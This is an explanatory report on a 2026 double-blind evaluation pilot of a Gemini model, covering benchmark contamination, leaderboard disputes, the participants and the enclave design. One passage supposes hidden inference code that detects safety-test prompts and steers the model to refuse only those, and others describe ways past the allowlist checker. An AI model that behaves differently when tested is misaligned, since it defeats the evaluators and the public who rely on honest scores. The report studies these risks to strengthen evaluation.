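# Google DeepMind's August 2026 double-blind evaluation pilot: who took part, what it reported and how it was received

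## Why testers hide their questions and developers hide their models

On 27 August 2026 Google DeepMind, Google's AI research division, announced that outside testers had run secret test questions on one of its Gemini models. The questions and the model were both placed in a sealed, encrypted area of a computer, so Google could not read the questions and the testers could not copy the model. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) presents this as a first for a proprietary frontier model and names four partners: AVERI, MLCommons, the Singapore AI Safety Institute and OpenMined.

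### What each side has to protect

A language model such as Gemini is, in practice, a very long list of numbers called weights, which training adjusts until the model gives useful answers. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run, study or alter the model without the developer's help. Some developers publish their weights, but Google keeps Gemini's private, which makes Gemini a closed model. Outsiders send prompts through Google's app or its API (the interface that lets other programs use the model), and Google's computers run the model and send back answers.

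A benchmark is a fixed set of test prompts with a rule for scoring the answers. The prompts may be mathematics problems with known solutions, or requests for dangerous help that a safe model should refuse. People use the score to estimate how well the model would do on similar prompts. That estimate is unreliable if the test was in the model's training data, a problem researchers call contamination, much as an exam result means little if the student has already seen the questions.

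The simplest way for test questions to get into a model's training data is through the web. Developers train on enormous collections of online text, which can include benchmarks that somebody has posted. An evaluator can prevent this by never publishing the prompts. But the evaluator still has to run the test, and a closed model runs only on machines that its developer controls.

*Double Blind Evals*, the pilot's technical report (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026), describes how the evaluator's need for secrecy conflicts with the developer's. Prompts sent through an API reach the developer in plain text. If the model's weights are public, the evaluator can avoid this by downloading them and running the test on its own computers. Otherwise it would have to ask for a copy, and developers seldom agree, because the weights represent a huge investment and contain trade secrets and capabilities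 that others might misuse. Some evaluators do get direct access to weights, for work such as examining a model's internal activity, but they tend to have close ties to the developer and are often its employees. Trask and colleagues know of no outside evaluator who has received an unprotected copy of a frontier model's weights just to keep a benchmark secret.

Hiding the questions also benefits the developer, because a sceptic can discount a good result on any test Google had the chance to read, even if Google behaved honestly.

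### Contracts and zero-logging

The usual safeguard has been a contract that restricts what the developer may do with the evaluator's prompts. The developer may also agree to a zero-logging arrangement, under which its servers process each prompt, return the answer and keep no record. Isaac and colleagues write that such safeguards have long kept outside test prompts confidential. Trask and colleagues agree and report no case in which one failed, but they object that the evaluator has to take the arrangement on trust. The evaluator sees only the answers. It cannot inspect the developer's servers or search its training data, so it cannot confirm that logging was off, or that a copy kept for another purpose stayed out of the next training run. Such a leak could happen by accident without either party ever noticing.

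At least one evaluator assumes some leakage will occur and plans for it. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the ARC-AGI reasoning puzzles, requires zero-data-retention agreements from every developer whose models it tests. It still acknowledges "the possibility of limited leakage over time" and releases a new version of the benchmark about once a year to replace exposed puzzles. Its technical report, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), describes two groups of 120 unpublished puzzles. One group has passed through commercial APIs and is labelled "semi-private". The other is used for final scoring in the competition, and the report calls it fully private but only "theoretically" free from leakage.

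Evaluators can also give their material away without anyone breaking a promise. *Leak, Cheat, Repeat* (Balloccu, Schmidtová and colleagues, 2024) reviewed research papers that tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in the first year after ChatGPT's release. OpenAI's terms at that time allowed it to train on what people typed into the ChatGPT website, but it said it did not train on API data. Of 212 relevant papers, 90 (about 42%) had used the website. Together they gave OpenAI some 4.7 million items from 263 datasets, in some cases with the correct answers. Most of these papers date from before the API opened in March 2023, but many researchers kept using the website until September, some because it was free.

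This is a count of what OpenAI could have trained on, and nobody outside the company knows how much of it was used. The study is also dated, since it describes one company's terms in 2023, but its explanation of why such leaks are hard to clean up still holds. Researchers shorten test items, reword them or wrap them in instructions, so a developer that searches its data for exact copies will miss many. A test item that comes with instructions for doing the task is also probably better training material than the same item on a web page.

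### How much a leak changes a score

Suppose a model's true score on a benchmark is 70%, and a fifth of the items have leaked. If the model passes every leaked item, and those items are no easier than the rest, its reported score is 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 100% = 76%, which would put it ahead of a rival with a true score of 74%. The inflation equals the leaked share multiplied by the model's true failure rate, so weak models gain most. With the same leak, a true score of 40% would rise to 52%, and a true score of 95% would rise to 96%.

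An outsider who sees a real score doesn't know how many test items leaked or how reliably the model passes items it has already seen. Researchers have tried to estimate both.

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Benchmark Leakage in Large Language Models*, looked for traces of leaked benchmark items in 31 models without seeing the models' training data. They used GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems, and MATH, a set of competition problems. Each has a training split for developers to train on and a test split for evaluation. A model that has memorised a text should predict its exact wording better than a paraphrase, so the researchers had ChatGPT write three reworded versions of each benchmark and compared how well each model predicted the original and the reworded versions.

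The researchers measured how well a model predicts text in two ways. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability that the model gives to each successive token (a word or piece of a word), so a low value means it predicted the text well. For n-gram accuracy, a cruder measure, they cut a problem off at five points and checked whether the model continued with exactly the right next few tokens. In one of their illustrations, a model gets 38.47% of these continuations right on the original training split and 21.52% on the paraphrases, a relative drop of 44%. They then subtracted the drop on the test split from the drop on the training split. A large positive difference suggests that the model was trained on the training split, and a strongly negative one suggests that it had seen the test split.

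About half of the 31 models showed signs of exposure. Trask and colleagues reasonably cite this figure as strong evidence of benchmark leakage, but it mainly reflects exposure to the training splits. Xu and colleagues consider training on those splits acceptable, but object that developers often fail to disclose it, which makes comparisons between models unfair. Their evidence that test questions leaked is weaker. The clearest case is Qwen-1.8B, a small Chinese model, which correctly continued all five snippets for 223 problems in the GSM8K training split, 67 in the MATH training split and 25 in the MATH test split.

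The method can also miss a leak completely. If both splits leaked, the two drops cancel and the model looks clean. Aquila2-34B, another Chinese model, had accidentally trained on the whole GSM8K test set, but the snippet check missed it because the model had evidently learned the problems in a different format, with "The answer is" where the original has a row of symbols. Closed models are harder to check because their APIs often don't return the probabilities needed to calculate perplexity. An evaluator who suspects that a closed model has seen the test prompts therefore has few good ways to find out, which is a strong argument for not exposing the prompts in the first place.

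How much a model gains from having test items in its training data is easier to study, because researchers can add the items on purpose. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained dozens of small models from scratch, with 34 million to 344 million weights, and mixed between 0 and 3,162 copies of the 5,000 MATH test problems into their training text. Models trained on up to about 10 copies scored hardly better than those trained on none. At around 100 copies, scores rose sharply to the maximum. Larger models gained more from the same number of copies.

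When the researchers reworded the problems, or kept the wording and changed the numbers, even the most contaminated models scored practically zero, like the clean ones. None of their earlier advantage came from mathematical skill.

A subtler measure detected contamination well before it showed up as correct answers. Besides marking answers, the researchers recorded how well each model predicted the reference solutions. They fitted a curve to the clean models' errors and extended it to find the lowest error that extra computing could reach. A single copy of the test took almost all the contaminated models below that level.

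These numbers do not apply directly to a commercial system. By the paper's figures, 100 copies of MATH come to about 140 million tokens, or roughly 2% of the largest model's training text. A few hundred safety prompts that appeared once in the training text of a model thousands of times larger would be far weaker contamination. The researchers also found that further training on fresh text reduced the effect, as did selecting the model's output words more randomly, which cut some heavily contaminated scores by a factor of 40. But they added copies only during pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. They did not measure the effect of adding them in the shorter stages that follow, where each example counts for more and where prompts recovered from a developer's logs could be used.

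The arithmetic above, then, describes a worst case, because it assumes that a model passes every leaked item. Even if a fifth of the items leaked, the score might barely change.

### Who had seen FrontierMath

Doubt about who has seen a test can damage trust in a result even when nobody shows that a leak affected it. In December 2024 OpenAI unveiled its o3 model with a score of just over 25% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard, mostly unpublished mathematics problems on which earlier models had scored under 2%. The research organisation Epoch AI had built the benchmark, and the public learned only at o3's unveiling that OpenAI had funded it. *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal* (Meyer, 2025) reported that by January 2025 critics were attacking both organisations' handling of the matter.

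Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then laid out the terms. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and could see both the problems and the solutions. Epoch AI could test any company's models on the problems but needed OpenAI's written permission to show them to anyone else. It had also needed OpenAI's permission to reveal the company's involvement, and many of the mathematicians who wrote problems had not known about it. As a safeguard, Epoch AI was finishing another 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive, but that set was still incomplete when OpenAI reported o3's score.

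In *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, the economist Paul Romer thought the safeguard was inadequate because OpenAI would also own the 50 extra problems and see their wording. He wanted a test on problems that no one at OpenAI had seen. His objection has some force, because a company with good mathematicians can solve a problem once it has the wording, and withholding the solution only slows this down.

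None of these accounts contains evidence that OpenAI trained on the problems. But while Epoch AI was careful in its clarification to explain ownership and access, it didn't say what OpenAI was allowed to do with the problems, and no outsider could have checked what OpenAI did. Even without training on the questions, a developer that holds them can test successive drafts of a model on them and keep whichever changes raise the score.

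The arrangement continued after the dispute. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* still states that OpenAI has exclusive access to a subset of the benchmark. Epoch AI sells access to the programs that check solutions to its later *FrontierMath* collection of open problems, and commits to offering that access to everyone on the same basis.

A double-blind procedure would not have prevented this quarrel, because OpenAI got the problems through a funding contract before any test took place, and encrypted hardware protects prompts only while the test is running. The method can rule out the API as a source of leaks, provided that the evaluator has kept the prompts private until then.

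Secrecy also makes errors harder to catch. Because outsiders cannot read the questions, a hidden benchmark depends more on its makers' own checking. In June 2026, Epoch AI released a revision of FrontierMath that addressed errors in 42% of the problems.

### Twenty-seven variants on Chatbot Arena

Trask and colleagues open their case for secret testing with a scandal over Chatbot Arena, a public website that ranks models by users' votes. Anyone can enter a prompt, get answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that some developers had tested many unreleased versions of a model there and published only the score of the one they chose. Meta had 27 such private variants on the site in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, and Google had 10 over the first three months of 2025.

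Picking the highest of many scores lifts a developer's result even if every vote is honest, because each score is part skill and part luck, and the highest tends to be a lucky one. Singh and colleagues tested this by entering the same model twice under different names. The two entries scored 1052 and 1069 points, with four other models ranked between them. They also entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

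The site's operators, now called Arena, replied that the first pair of scores lies within the expected statistical noise and that every developer may test as many variants as capacity allows. They also called the advantage small, at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said it shrinks to nothing as new votes arrive. They are right about the noise, but the critics were objecting to developers choosing among noisy scores. The argument about size is more persuasive, at least for a ranking that keeps collecting votes after a model's release, but it applies less to a benchmark that an evaluator runs once. The critics also had a stake, since several of them worked at Cohere, a developer that competes on the site. The April 2026 version of Arena's policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, still lets developers test several variants anonymously and withdraw them. It marks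 a score as preliminary until enough votes have come in after release.

Hiding the prompts would not prevent this selective reporting, which doesn't depend on leaked questions. A developer could put each of 27 variants through a flawless double-blind test and announce only the best result. The remedies are rules about publication. Singh and colleagues proposed banning the withdrawal of scores once a model has been submitted and setting a public limit on private variants, for instance three at a time. Such rules would also have to cover which model took which test. Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later said of the Llama 4 benchmarks that the "Results were fudged a little bit" and, as The Decoder reported, that the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

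A developer that serves its own model to Chatbot Arena receives every prompt that users send to that model, and Singh and colleagues also tested whether training on such prompts helps. A model fine-tuned on data with no Arena material won 23.5% of its comparisons on ArenaHard, a fixed test built from similar prompts. When Arena material made up 70% of the data, the model won 49.9%. Arena objected that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and an AI judge, so its results are weak evidence about the live ranking. Even if that is right, a developer can gain from seeing the kind of question a test contains, without memorising the actual questions.

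### What the evidence says about Gemini

Only one of these investigations looked for contamination in a Gemini model. In February 2026 OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* described an audit of a popular benchmark of 500 programming tasks from public software projects. OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three other models, for up to 15 turns per task, and test what they had memorized. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash each reproduced details of the tasks or of the human-written fixes. Gemini 3 Flash supplied the exact code change when given little more than a task's identification number. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. It withdrew that recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after estimating that about 30% of the new tasks were broken for reasons unrelated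 to leaks.

The audit shows that current closed models, including a Gemini model, have learned public test material. It does not measure how many points that added to any model's score, and it provides no evidence about whether prompts have ever leaked through an API under a zero-logging agreement. Showing that a particular Gemini score was too high would require either finding the test items in Google's training data or measuring how much the score drops on equally hard questions the model could not have seen, and none of these studies did either.

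## Who took part and what each did

The pilot consisted of two tests of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Google supplied the model and the computers for both. OpenMined, a software nonprofit, supplied PySyft, the program the parties used to submit their private material and approve each other's code. AVERI, a think tank, ran the first test with prompts from MLCommons, which builds benchmarks. The Singapore AI Safety Institute then ran the second with its own prompts.

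| Participant | Kind of body | Part in the pilot | Authors on the technical report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google (DeepMind and Cloud) | Company | Supplied the model and the machines | 15 |
| MLCommons | Industry nonprofit | Supplied unused prompts for the first test | 2 |
| AVERI | Think tank | Ran the first test and judged the answers | 4 |
| Singapore AI Safety Institute | Publicly funded institute | Supplied the prompts for the second test and ran it | 1 |
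| OpenMined | Software nonprofit | Supplied PySyft | 9 |

The report has 30 authors, but the last column adds up to 31 because Andrew Trask, the first author, appears under both Google and OpenMined.

### Google

Google DeepMind develops Gemini, and Google Cloud rents out computing power. The pilot ran on Confidential Space, an enclave service that Google Cloud sells to other customers, so DeepMind's announcement also advertises a Google product.

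DeepMind had its own reasons to take part. Isaac and colleagues write that outside testers help the company find blind spots in its own testing, and they expect the method to matter most for sensitive tests, such as those on cybersecurity or those run by government bodies. An agency that refuses to send secret prompts through an ordinary API might agree to send them to an enclave, and Google would then learn something about its model that it otherwise could not.

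### MLCommons and the AILuminate benchmark

MLCommons falls under 501(c)(6), the US tax category for trade associations and similar business groups. It relies on sponsors and on volunteers from its members. More than 80 companies, universities and other bodies have contributed people to the working group behind AILuminate, its safety benchmark. They include Google, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and AVERI.

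AILuminate tests how a chatbot responds to requests that it should refuse or handle with care. Its 12 hazard categories are hate, defamation, suicide and self-harm, indiscriminate weapons, sexual content, the sexual exploitation of children, sex crimes, violent crimes, nonviolent crimes, breaches of privacy, breaches of intellectual property, and specialised advice on subjects such as health or law. The benchmark has since grown into a family that includes French and Chinese versions and a test of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards). MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* reports that the family contains 59,624 prompts and has been used to test 109 models.

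MLCommons offers practice prompts that developers can use on their own models. It keeps other prompts hidden for the Official Benchmark, the formal test that it administers itself. According to its *Robust Assessment Standard*, MLCommons sends the model the prompts, records its answers, and has a set of specialised AI models decide which answers violate the benchmark's guidelines. The model then receives one of five grades, from Poor to Excellent. The benchmark's technical paper, *AILuminate*, acknowledges that this judging is uncertain and that each test item is a single exchange, which cannot show how a model behaves over a long conversation.

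MLCommons publishes an overall grade for each model and a separate grade for each hazard. In the French results, for example, it rated Gemma 2 9b, a small Google model with public weights, Good. Developers can keep their models out of the table, and the same page lists models from xAI, Tencent and NVIDIA that qualified but were left out because their developers had prohibited testing or asked MLCommons to omit the results.

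The pilot used prompts from MLCommons' reserve set, not the practice or hidden prompts. MLCommons keeps the reserve set to replace prompts that have been in use for too long, and no model had processed it before. AVERI ran the test instead of MLCommons, and AVERI's staff judged the answers. Even if AVERI published its findings, they would therefore not be an official AILuminate grade, and readers could not safely compare them with other models' grades.

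A test that leaves no copy of the prompts with the developer would let MLCommons use each set of safety prompts for longer, which matters because good prompts take time and money to write. Trask and colleagues mention that MedPerf, the MLCommons platform for testing medical AI on data that never leaves the hospital, had already evaluated encrypted medical imaging models inside Google's Confidential Space enclaves.

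### AVERI

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) is a US charity that wants outside audits of the leading AI developers to become routine. Miles Brundage, who left OpenAI in October 2024 after seven years there, cofounded it in 2025 and launched it publicly in January 2026. At the launch, Kahn (2026) reported in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* that AVERI had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it was seeking to pay for 14 staff and two years of work.

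AVERI's money came from foundations, a venture firm, a company that insures AI risks, wealthy individuals, and some current and former employees of AI developers. Brundage says in *The Launch of AVERI* that no single donor provides most of it. AVERI refuses cash from frontier AI companies and their executives but accepts API credits, which let it use a company's models for free. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) lists six companies whose credits AVERI accepts, including Google DeepMind. Brundage said in a reply on X, quoted by MINT Research, that AVERI did the Gemini test unpaid.

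Brundage's launch post for AVERI mentioned plans for a few trial audits, with the aim of going "from 0 to 1 rather than 1 to 100", and the Gemini test fits that description. Kahn reported, however, that AVERI was "not interested in conducting audits itself", and *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, objected that AVERI therefore left open who would do the auditing and on what basis.

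In the pilot, AVERI encrypted the prompts, decrypted the model's answers and judged them. According to MINT Research, AVERI then gave Google a confidential report on its findings. AVERI doesn't sell audits, so it had no fee to lose by being harsh, but it had a reason to want the pilot to succeed. It argues that auditors need deep access to private information, and developers can object that such access would endanger their secrets. A working example helps AVERI answer that objection.

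### The Singapore AI Safety Institute

Singapore's institute is a partnership between the Digital Trust Centre, a national research centre at Nanyang Technological University, and the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency. The centre does the technical work, while IMDA sets policy and deals with other countries' institutes. According to Singapore AISI's *About Us*, the centre has drawn on a $50 million grant from IMDA and Singapore's National Research Foundation since October 2022.

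Much of the institute's testing concerns languages and cultures that English-language benchmarks miss. It has worked with Japan's institute on translating local safety benchmarks, and with Canada's on whether AI judges mark answers consistently across languages. For the pilot, it wrote prompts meant to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore's context. MLCommons has prompts in reserve if some leak, but a small institute with a specialised set may find a leak much harder to recover from, so it has more to gain from hiding its prompts.

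The pilot also suited the centre's research. Besides AI safety, the centre studies technologies that let organisations share data without having to trust one another, and it runs a testing environment where businesses can try them.

### OpenMined

OpenMined is a US charity that has been developing PySyft since 2017, with help from more than 400 contributors. The software lets one organisation run an agreed calculation on another's data without seeing the data. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes years of work on practical problems that academic research had mostly ignored, such as connecting two organisations without opening new holes in their firewalls and keeping them working together when they update the software at different times.

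The Gemini pilot was OpenMined's first case where both sides had something to lose. Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute tried PySyft together in 2024, but they used GPT-2, an old public model, and part of a public dataset. OpenMined's announcement of the pilot ends by asking readers for donations and inviting other institutions to try the method.

OpenMined's current support includes a multi-year commitment from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy. It also thanks Google for early funding of PySyft, along with Microsoft, Twitter, Meta, a Georgetown University research centre and the Christchurch Call, an initiative against extremist content online. OpenMined does not say how much any of them gave.

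### Ties between the participants

These organisations had ties to one another before the pilot. Coefficient Giving funds both AVERI and OpenMined. Trask, William Isaac and several colleagues wrote a 2020 paper on the ideas behind PySyft, and Isaac also co-wrote DeepMind's announcement. OpenMined names Isaac and Brundage among the people who have guided PySyft over the years. IMDA, the agency responsible for Singapore's institute, owns the AI Verify Foundation, a partner of MLCommons.

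The benchmark connects AVERI with Google. Trask and colleagues disclose that AVERI's representatives belonged to the MLCommons working groups that wrote the hazard definitions and the criteria for a violation, so AVERI judged Gemini by rules its own people had helped write. MLCommons also lists Google and Google DeepMind as contributors to the working group, although the technical report does not specify whether their staff worked on these criteria. Outside suppliers provided the prompts under strict non-disclosure terms, and MLCommons did not share them "broadly" with working group members. That wording suggests that a few members, who are not named, may have seen some of them.

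Google announced no safety score, so its ties to the other participants could not have produced a flattering one. Those ties bear more on the claim that the method worked, because every participant wanted it to work. Google had a cloud service to promote, AVERI had an argument to support, and OpenMined had spent nearly a decade on the software. Trask and colleagues name nobody whose job was to break the system, and half of them work for Google, whose model was under test.

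Google did not rewrite all of its code in a form that AVERI, the evaluator, could inspect, and AVERI accepted this. That may well have been sensible for a first trial, but an outsider cannot tell whether an evaluator with no stake in the method would have agreed.

There is still a good case for starting with people who know each other. Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code review were a bigger obstacle than computing costs, and both go faster when someone understands what each side needs. OpenMined praises Google's security, legal and engineering staff for engaging seriously with unfamiliar infrastructure. A hostile evaluator might have spent a year negotiating without running a test. AVERI's part in writing the hazard criteria is also an advantage, since its staff presumably knew how MLCommons meant them to be applied.

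The method is also meant to work between parties that don't trust each other. Each party checks for itself what software the enclave is running before it sends anything secret, and a rival could make the same checks. To the extent that the checks work, Trask's post at Google matters little. The pilot shows that cooperative organisations can complete the procedure, but it is less clear whether organisations that distrust each other could. The Singapore test comes closest to showing this, because a public institute brought its own prompts and did not depend on AVERI or MLCommons, though it used the same software on the same company's machines.

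### Whether anyone else has joined

No other developer appears to have joined or repeated the pilot by early December 2026. The November version of the technical report still lists Google as the only company to have put a model through the procedure. Anthropic's part in the 2024 trial comes closest to a second case, but it did not supply a model of its own.

Other companies have adopted similar hardware for a different purpose, to keep customers' data private. *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026) reported in September that the Canadian developer Cohere had begun processing business customers' prompts in a form that neither Cohere nor the cloud provider could read. Cohere also plans to publish the software that runs the service so outside auditors can confirm that it keeps no logs. According to *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026), OpenAI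 said in November that it was testing a private service of this kind, and both OpenAI and Anthropic had earlier published white papers on the subject.

These services could matter for evaluation. If a developer let customers send prompts it could not read, and let them verify that it could not read them, an evaluator could sign up as a customer and run a secret benchmark without arranging a special pilot. Neither Kerner nor Miller reports that anyone has done so.

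An evaluator would also have to check the particular service carefully. Miller describes a recent experiment in which the security researcher HD Moore planted fake secrets in prompts to many AI providers and watched for anyone who tried to use them. OpenRouter, which forwards customers' prompts to other companies' models, afterwards disconnected three providers. One of them was apparently Phala, which runs all its models in enclaves.

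## How the method is designed to keep prompts and weights secret

An enclave runs whatever software its owner loads, and that software could copy every prompt to the owner, so running a model in an enclave, as Phala does, does not by itself keep prompts secret. Trask and colleagues therefore start from a modest guarantee, which protects one customer from a cloud company, and extend it to protect two customers from each other, even when each hides part of its code.

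### One user against the operator

Ordinary encryption protects data stored on a disk or crossing a network. But to compute with the data, a processor normally needs it unencrypted in memory, where whoever runs the machine can read it. The operator could also run a different program from the one the customer requested and return made-up results. Trask and colleagues use "privacy" for protection against snooping and "veracity" for protection against a swapped program.

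An enclave is an area of a computer whose memory the hardware encrypts so that even the machine's operator cannot read it. At the factory, the manufacturer burns different secret numbers into each chip. The chip uses these numbers to derive a private key, with which it signs statements, and a matching public key, with which anyone can check the signatures. The manufacturer publishes a certificate for each public key, so a customer can tell a genuine chip from a program imitating one.

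For privacy, the chip generates a separate, temporary key when the enclave starts, uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory, and destroys it when the enclave stops. Software inside the enclave also encrypts whatever it writes to disk, with keys that exist only in the protected memory. An operator who pulled out the memory modules or the disk would find only scrambled data.

To let others verify the software in the enclave, the chip signs a hash of it. A hash is a short fingerprint that a standard formula computes from a file of any length. The same file always gives the same hash, changing a single character gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to create a different file with the same hash. The signed statement is called an attestation, and a customer can demand one before sending any data.

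Trask and colleagues claim only that this prevents the operator from cheating alone. An operator could still cheat with the manufacturer's help, or if the secrets in the chip leaked. The protection is therefore useful to a customer who thinks the operator and the manufacturer are unlikely to collude. The evaluators in the pilot needed it more than most cloud customers do, because Google both ran the machines and owned the model under test.

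### How a user checks the software

A signed hash identifies a program but does not make it safe. If an enclave runs a service that lets administrators log in remotely, the chip could correctly sign the hash of all its software, and an administrator could then log in and change the code. An enclave therefore needs a cut-down operating system, with no screen, keyboard or remote login, and applications that are restricted in where they can send data.

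The trusted computing base is all the firmware and software that must behave correctly for the guarantees to hold. Here it includes the firmware that starts the machine, the core of the operating system and the application itself. A flaw at any level could undo the protection, so a user has to know that the enclave is running exactly this software. Trask and colleagues rely on three mechanisms for this.

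**Measurement.** Each layer of software hashes the next layer before handing over control. An altered operating system cannot cover its tracks, because the layer below has already recorded its hash. One common way to combine the hashes is

M₁ = H(L₁), and then Mᵢ = H(Mᵢ₋₁ ‖ H(Lᵢ)),

where Lᵢ is the i-th layer, H is the hash function and ‖ means writing one value after the other. The final M depends on every layer and on their order.

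**Reproducible builds.** A build process turns the source code that programmers write into the file that a machine runs. Two builds of the same source often differ slightly, for instance because the process records the time. A reproducible build removes these differences, so anyone who starts from the public source gets an identical file with an identical hash. Without this, an evaluator could confirm that the enclave was running a fixed program but would not know which one. Evaluators who lack the time or skill to rebuild the software can use the hashes that others publish, and one honest rebuilder who reports a mismatch is enough to expose a substitution.

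The evaluator picks a fresh random number, called a nonce, and requests an attestation that includes it. It then checks the manufacturer's signature, confirms that the nonce is there, and compares the measurements with the ones it expects. Each party does this itself, so neither has to rely on the other's results.

Suppose an evaluator has rebuilt the software and expects a final hash that begins 7c41. One settings file contains the line "save prompts: no". Someone working for the operator changes "no" to "yes" and starts the enclave. The altered file produces a different hash, say e09b, and the chip signs that hash because it signs only what it measured. The evaluator sees that the hashes don't match and withholds its prompts, without having to find out which file changed or why.

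The operator might try sending an old attestation from when the enclave ran the unaltered software, but it would lack the current nonce. The operator could also forward a new attestation from an unaltered enclave elsewhere while collecting the prompts on the altered machine. To prevent this, every enclave creates a new key pair when it starts and puts the public key in its attestation. The evaluator uses that key to set up an encrypted connection, which only the enclave that produced the attestation can read.

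These checks catch any departure from the agreed software, but not a mistake in the software itself. If the public source contained a bug that saved prompts, every hash would still match. Publishing the source lets people look for such bugs but doesn't guarantee that anyone will.

Nobody outside the chip company can rebuild the lowest layers, which are the processor's internal code and the firmware of its security unit. Trask and colleagues argue that this adds little to what a user must trust, since the same company already vouches for the attestation. The company ships the same firmware to every customer, so an operator cannot install a special version to spy on one evaluator. A user can also refuse to deal with a machine whose firmware is too old. These measures are good protection against a targeted attack but weaker protection against an undiscovered flaw, which would affect every customer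 at once.

### Two users who distrust each other

A double-blind evaluation also has to protect the two users of the machine from each other. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, give a formal definition of this difficulty. Let P_M be the information that the model's owner wants to hide and R_M the information that it needs from the evaluator. Let P_E and R_E be the same for the evaluator. A mutual privacy problem exists when

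P_M ∩ R_E ≠ ∅ and P_E ∩ R_M ≠ ∅,

that is, when each side needs something that the other wants to hide. It is easy to see what the evaluator needs from the developer. In the other direction, a developer has no direct need to read the test prompts, but it may want proof that the evaluator is staying within agreed limits, and the obvious way to get that proof is to watch what the evaluator types.

Trask and colleagues explain the solution with a standard puzzle from cryptography, the millionaires' problem. Two millionaires want to know which of them is richer without revealing their bank balances. One of them starts an enclave with a short open-source program that accepts a balance from each, announces who has more, deletes everything and shuts down. Before sending their balances, both read the program and check the attestation to confirm that the enclave is running it. If one has $3 million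 and the other $5 million, the poorer learns only that the other has more than $3 million, and the richer learns only that the other has less than $5 million.

The program must answer only once. If it allowed repeated runs, one millionaire could enter false balances and halve the possible range of the other's balance each time. After 24 runs, that person would know any balance up to about $16 million to the nearest dollar, because 2²⁴ is roughly 16.8 million. An enclave enforces whatever rules both users approved, so it would not prevent this if they had carelessly approved a program that allowed repeated runs.

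The same arrangement provides most of what a double-blind evaluation needs, with prompts and weights in place of bank balances. Both sides approve a program that feeds the prompts to the model, and neither sees what the other supplies.

### Hiding the code as well as the data

The millionaires could both read the whole program, but a developer and an evaluator may not want to show each other their code. The developer must supply inference code, the program that uses the weights to produce answers, and this can reveal how the model is built. The 2024 trial with Anthropic, described in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, left this problem open. The evaluator could see the model's whole architecture, which did no harm because the model was already public.

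An evaluator can also have reason to hide its code, because a developer that knows exactly how answers are marked could improve the mark without making the model any safer. Bucknall and colleagues compare this to Volkswagen's emissions scandal, in which cars detected the official test from signs such as speed and the position of the steering wheel, and ran their emission controls properly only during it. Yet many earlier proposals for private audits, including one from OpenMined in 2023, required the model's owner to read all the audit code.

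The same conflict arises outside AI. *INTCC* (2026) concerns companies that process other people's sensitive data in the cloud. It treats the reviewer as a possible thief, because someone who reads code to check it can also copy it.

Trask and colleagues' solution relies on the fact that inference code consists largely of elementary operations, such as adding two arrays of numbers or multiplying two matrices. These operations come from public libraries such as PyTorch and JAX, so the only secret is which ones a developer uses and in what order. The developer can therefore black out the sensitive parts of its code and let a program check them instead of a person.

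The checking program, OpenMined's syft-restrict, confirms that the blacked-out code calls only operations on an agreed allowlist. The list includes arithmetic and excludes anything that could open a network connection or write data where it could leave the enclave. Suppose a blacked-out passage multiplies the encoded prompt by a matrix, adds another array, and then sends a copy to an outside address. The checker would allow the arithmetic but reject the passage because of the last instruction. If the passage contained only the arithmetic, the evaluator could approve it without reading it, knowing that it could not send the prompts out.

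Secrecy depends heavily on the list of permitted operations. If one of them had an overlooked side effect, such as saving a file for debugging, hidden code could use it to get data out. Trask and colleagues set out the principle but report no attempt to defeat the checker. The pilot followed the principle only in part, because the check did not cover some of Google's code.

The allowlist also gives an evaluator who reads only part of the inference code better protection against a leak than against a rigged test. It limits where hidden code can send data but does not show what that code computes. Hidden code could use arithmetic alone to detect prompts that look like a safety test and steer the model towards refusing them. The attestation would still be accurate, because the approved code would be the code that ran. Bucknall and colleagues describe a related temptation to give the evaluator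 one version of a model and the public another. Nobody has accused Google of doing either.

### What the released answers can carry

With the network blocked, the only way information can still leave the enclave is through the result the test has to produce. How much that result could reveal depends on who receives it.

If the developer received the model's answers, it could reconstruct many of the prompts. Refusals usually mention what was requested, and answers that comply reveal even more. Malicious inference code could also copy each prompt into the answer. An allowlist would not stop this, because copying an array is a harmless operation in itself. The prompts therefore stay secret only if the evaluator alone receives the answers. According to OpenMined, Google could see neither the prompts nor the responses in the pilot.

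A bare score is much safer to share. A score out of 1,000 has 1,001 possible values, so it carries about 10 bits of information, too little to hold even a short sentence. However, a developer that received scores from many runs could gradually learn more.

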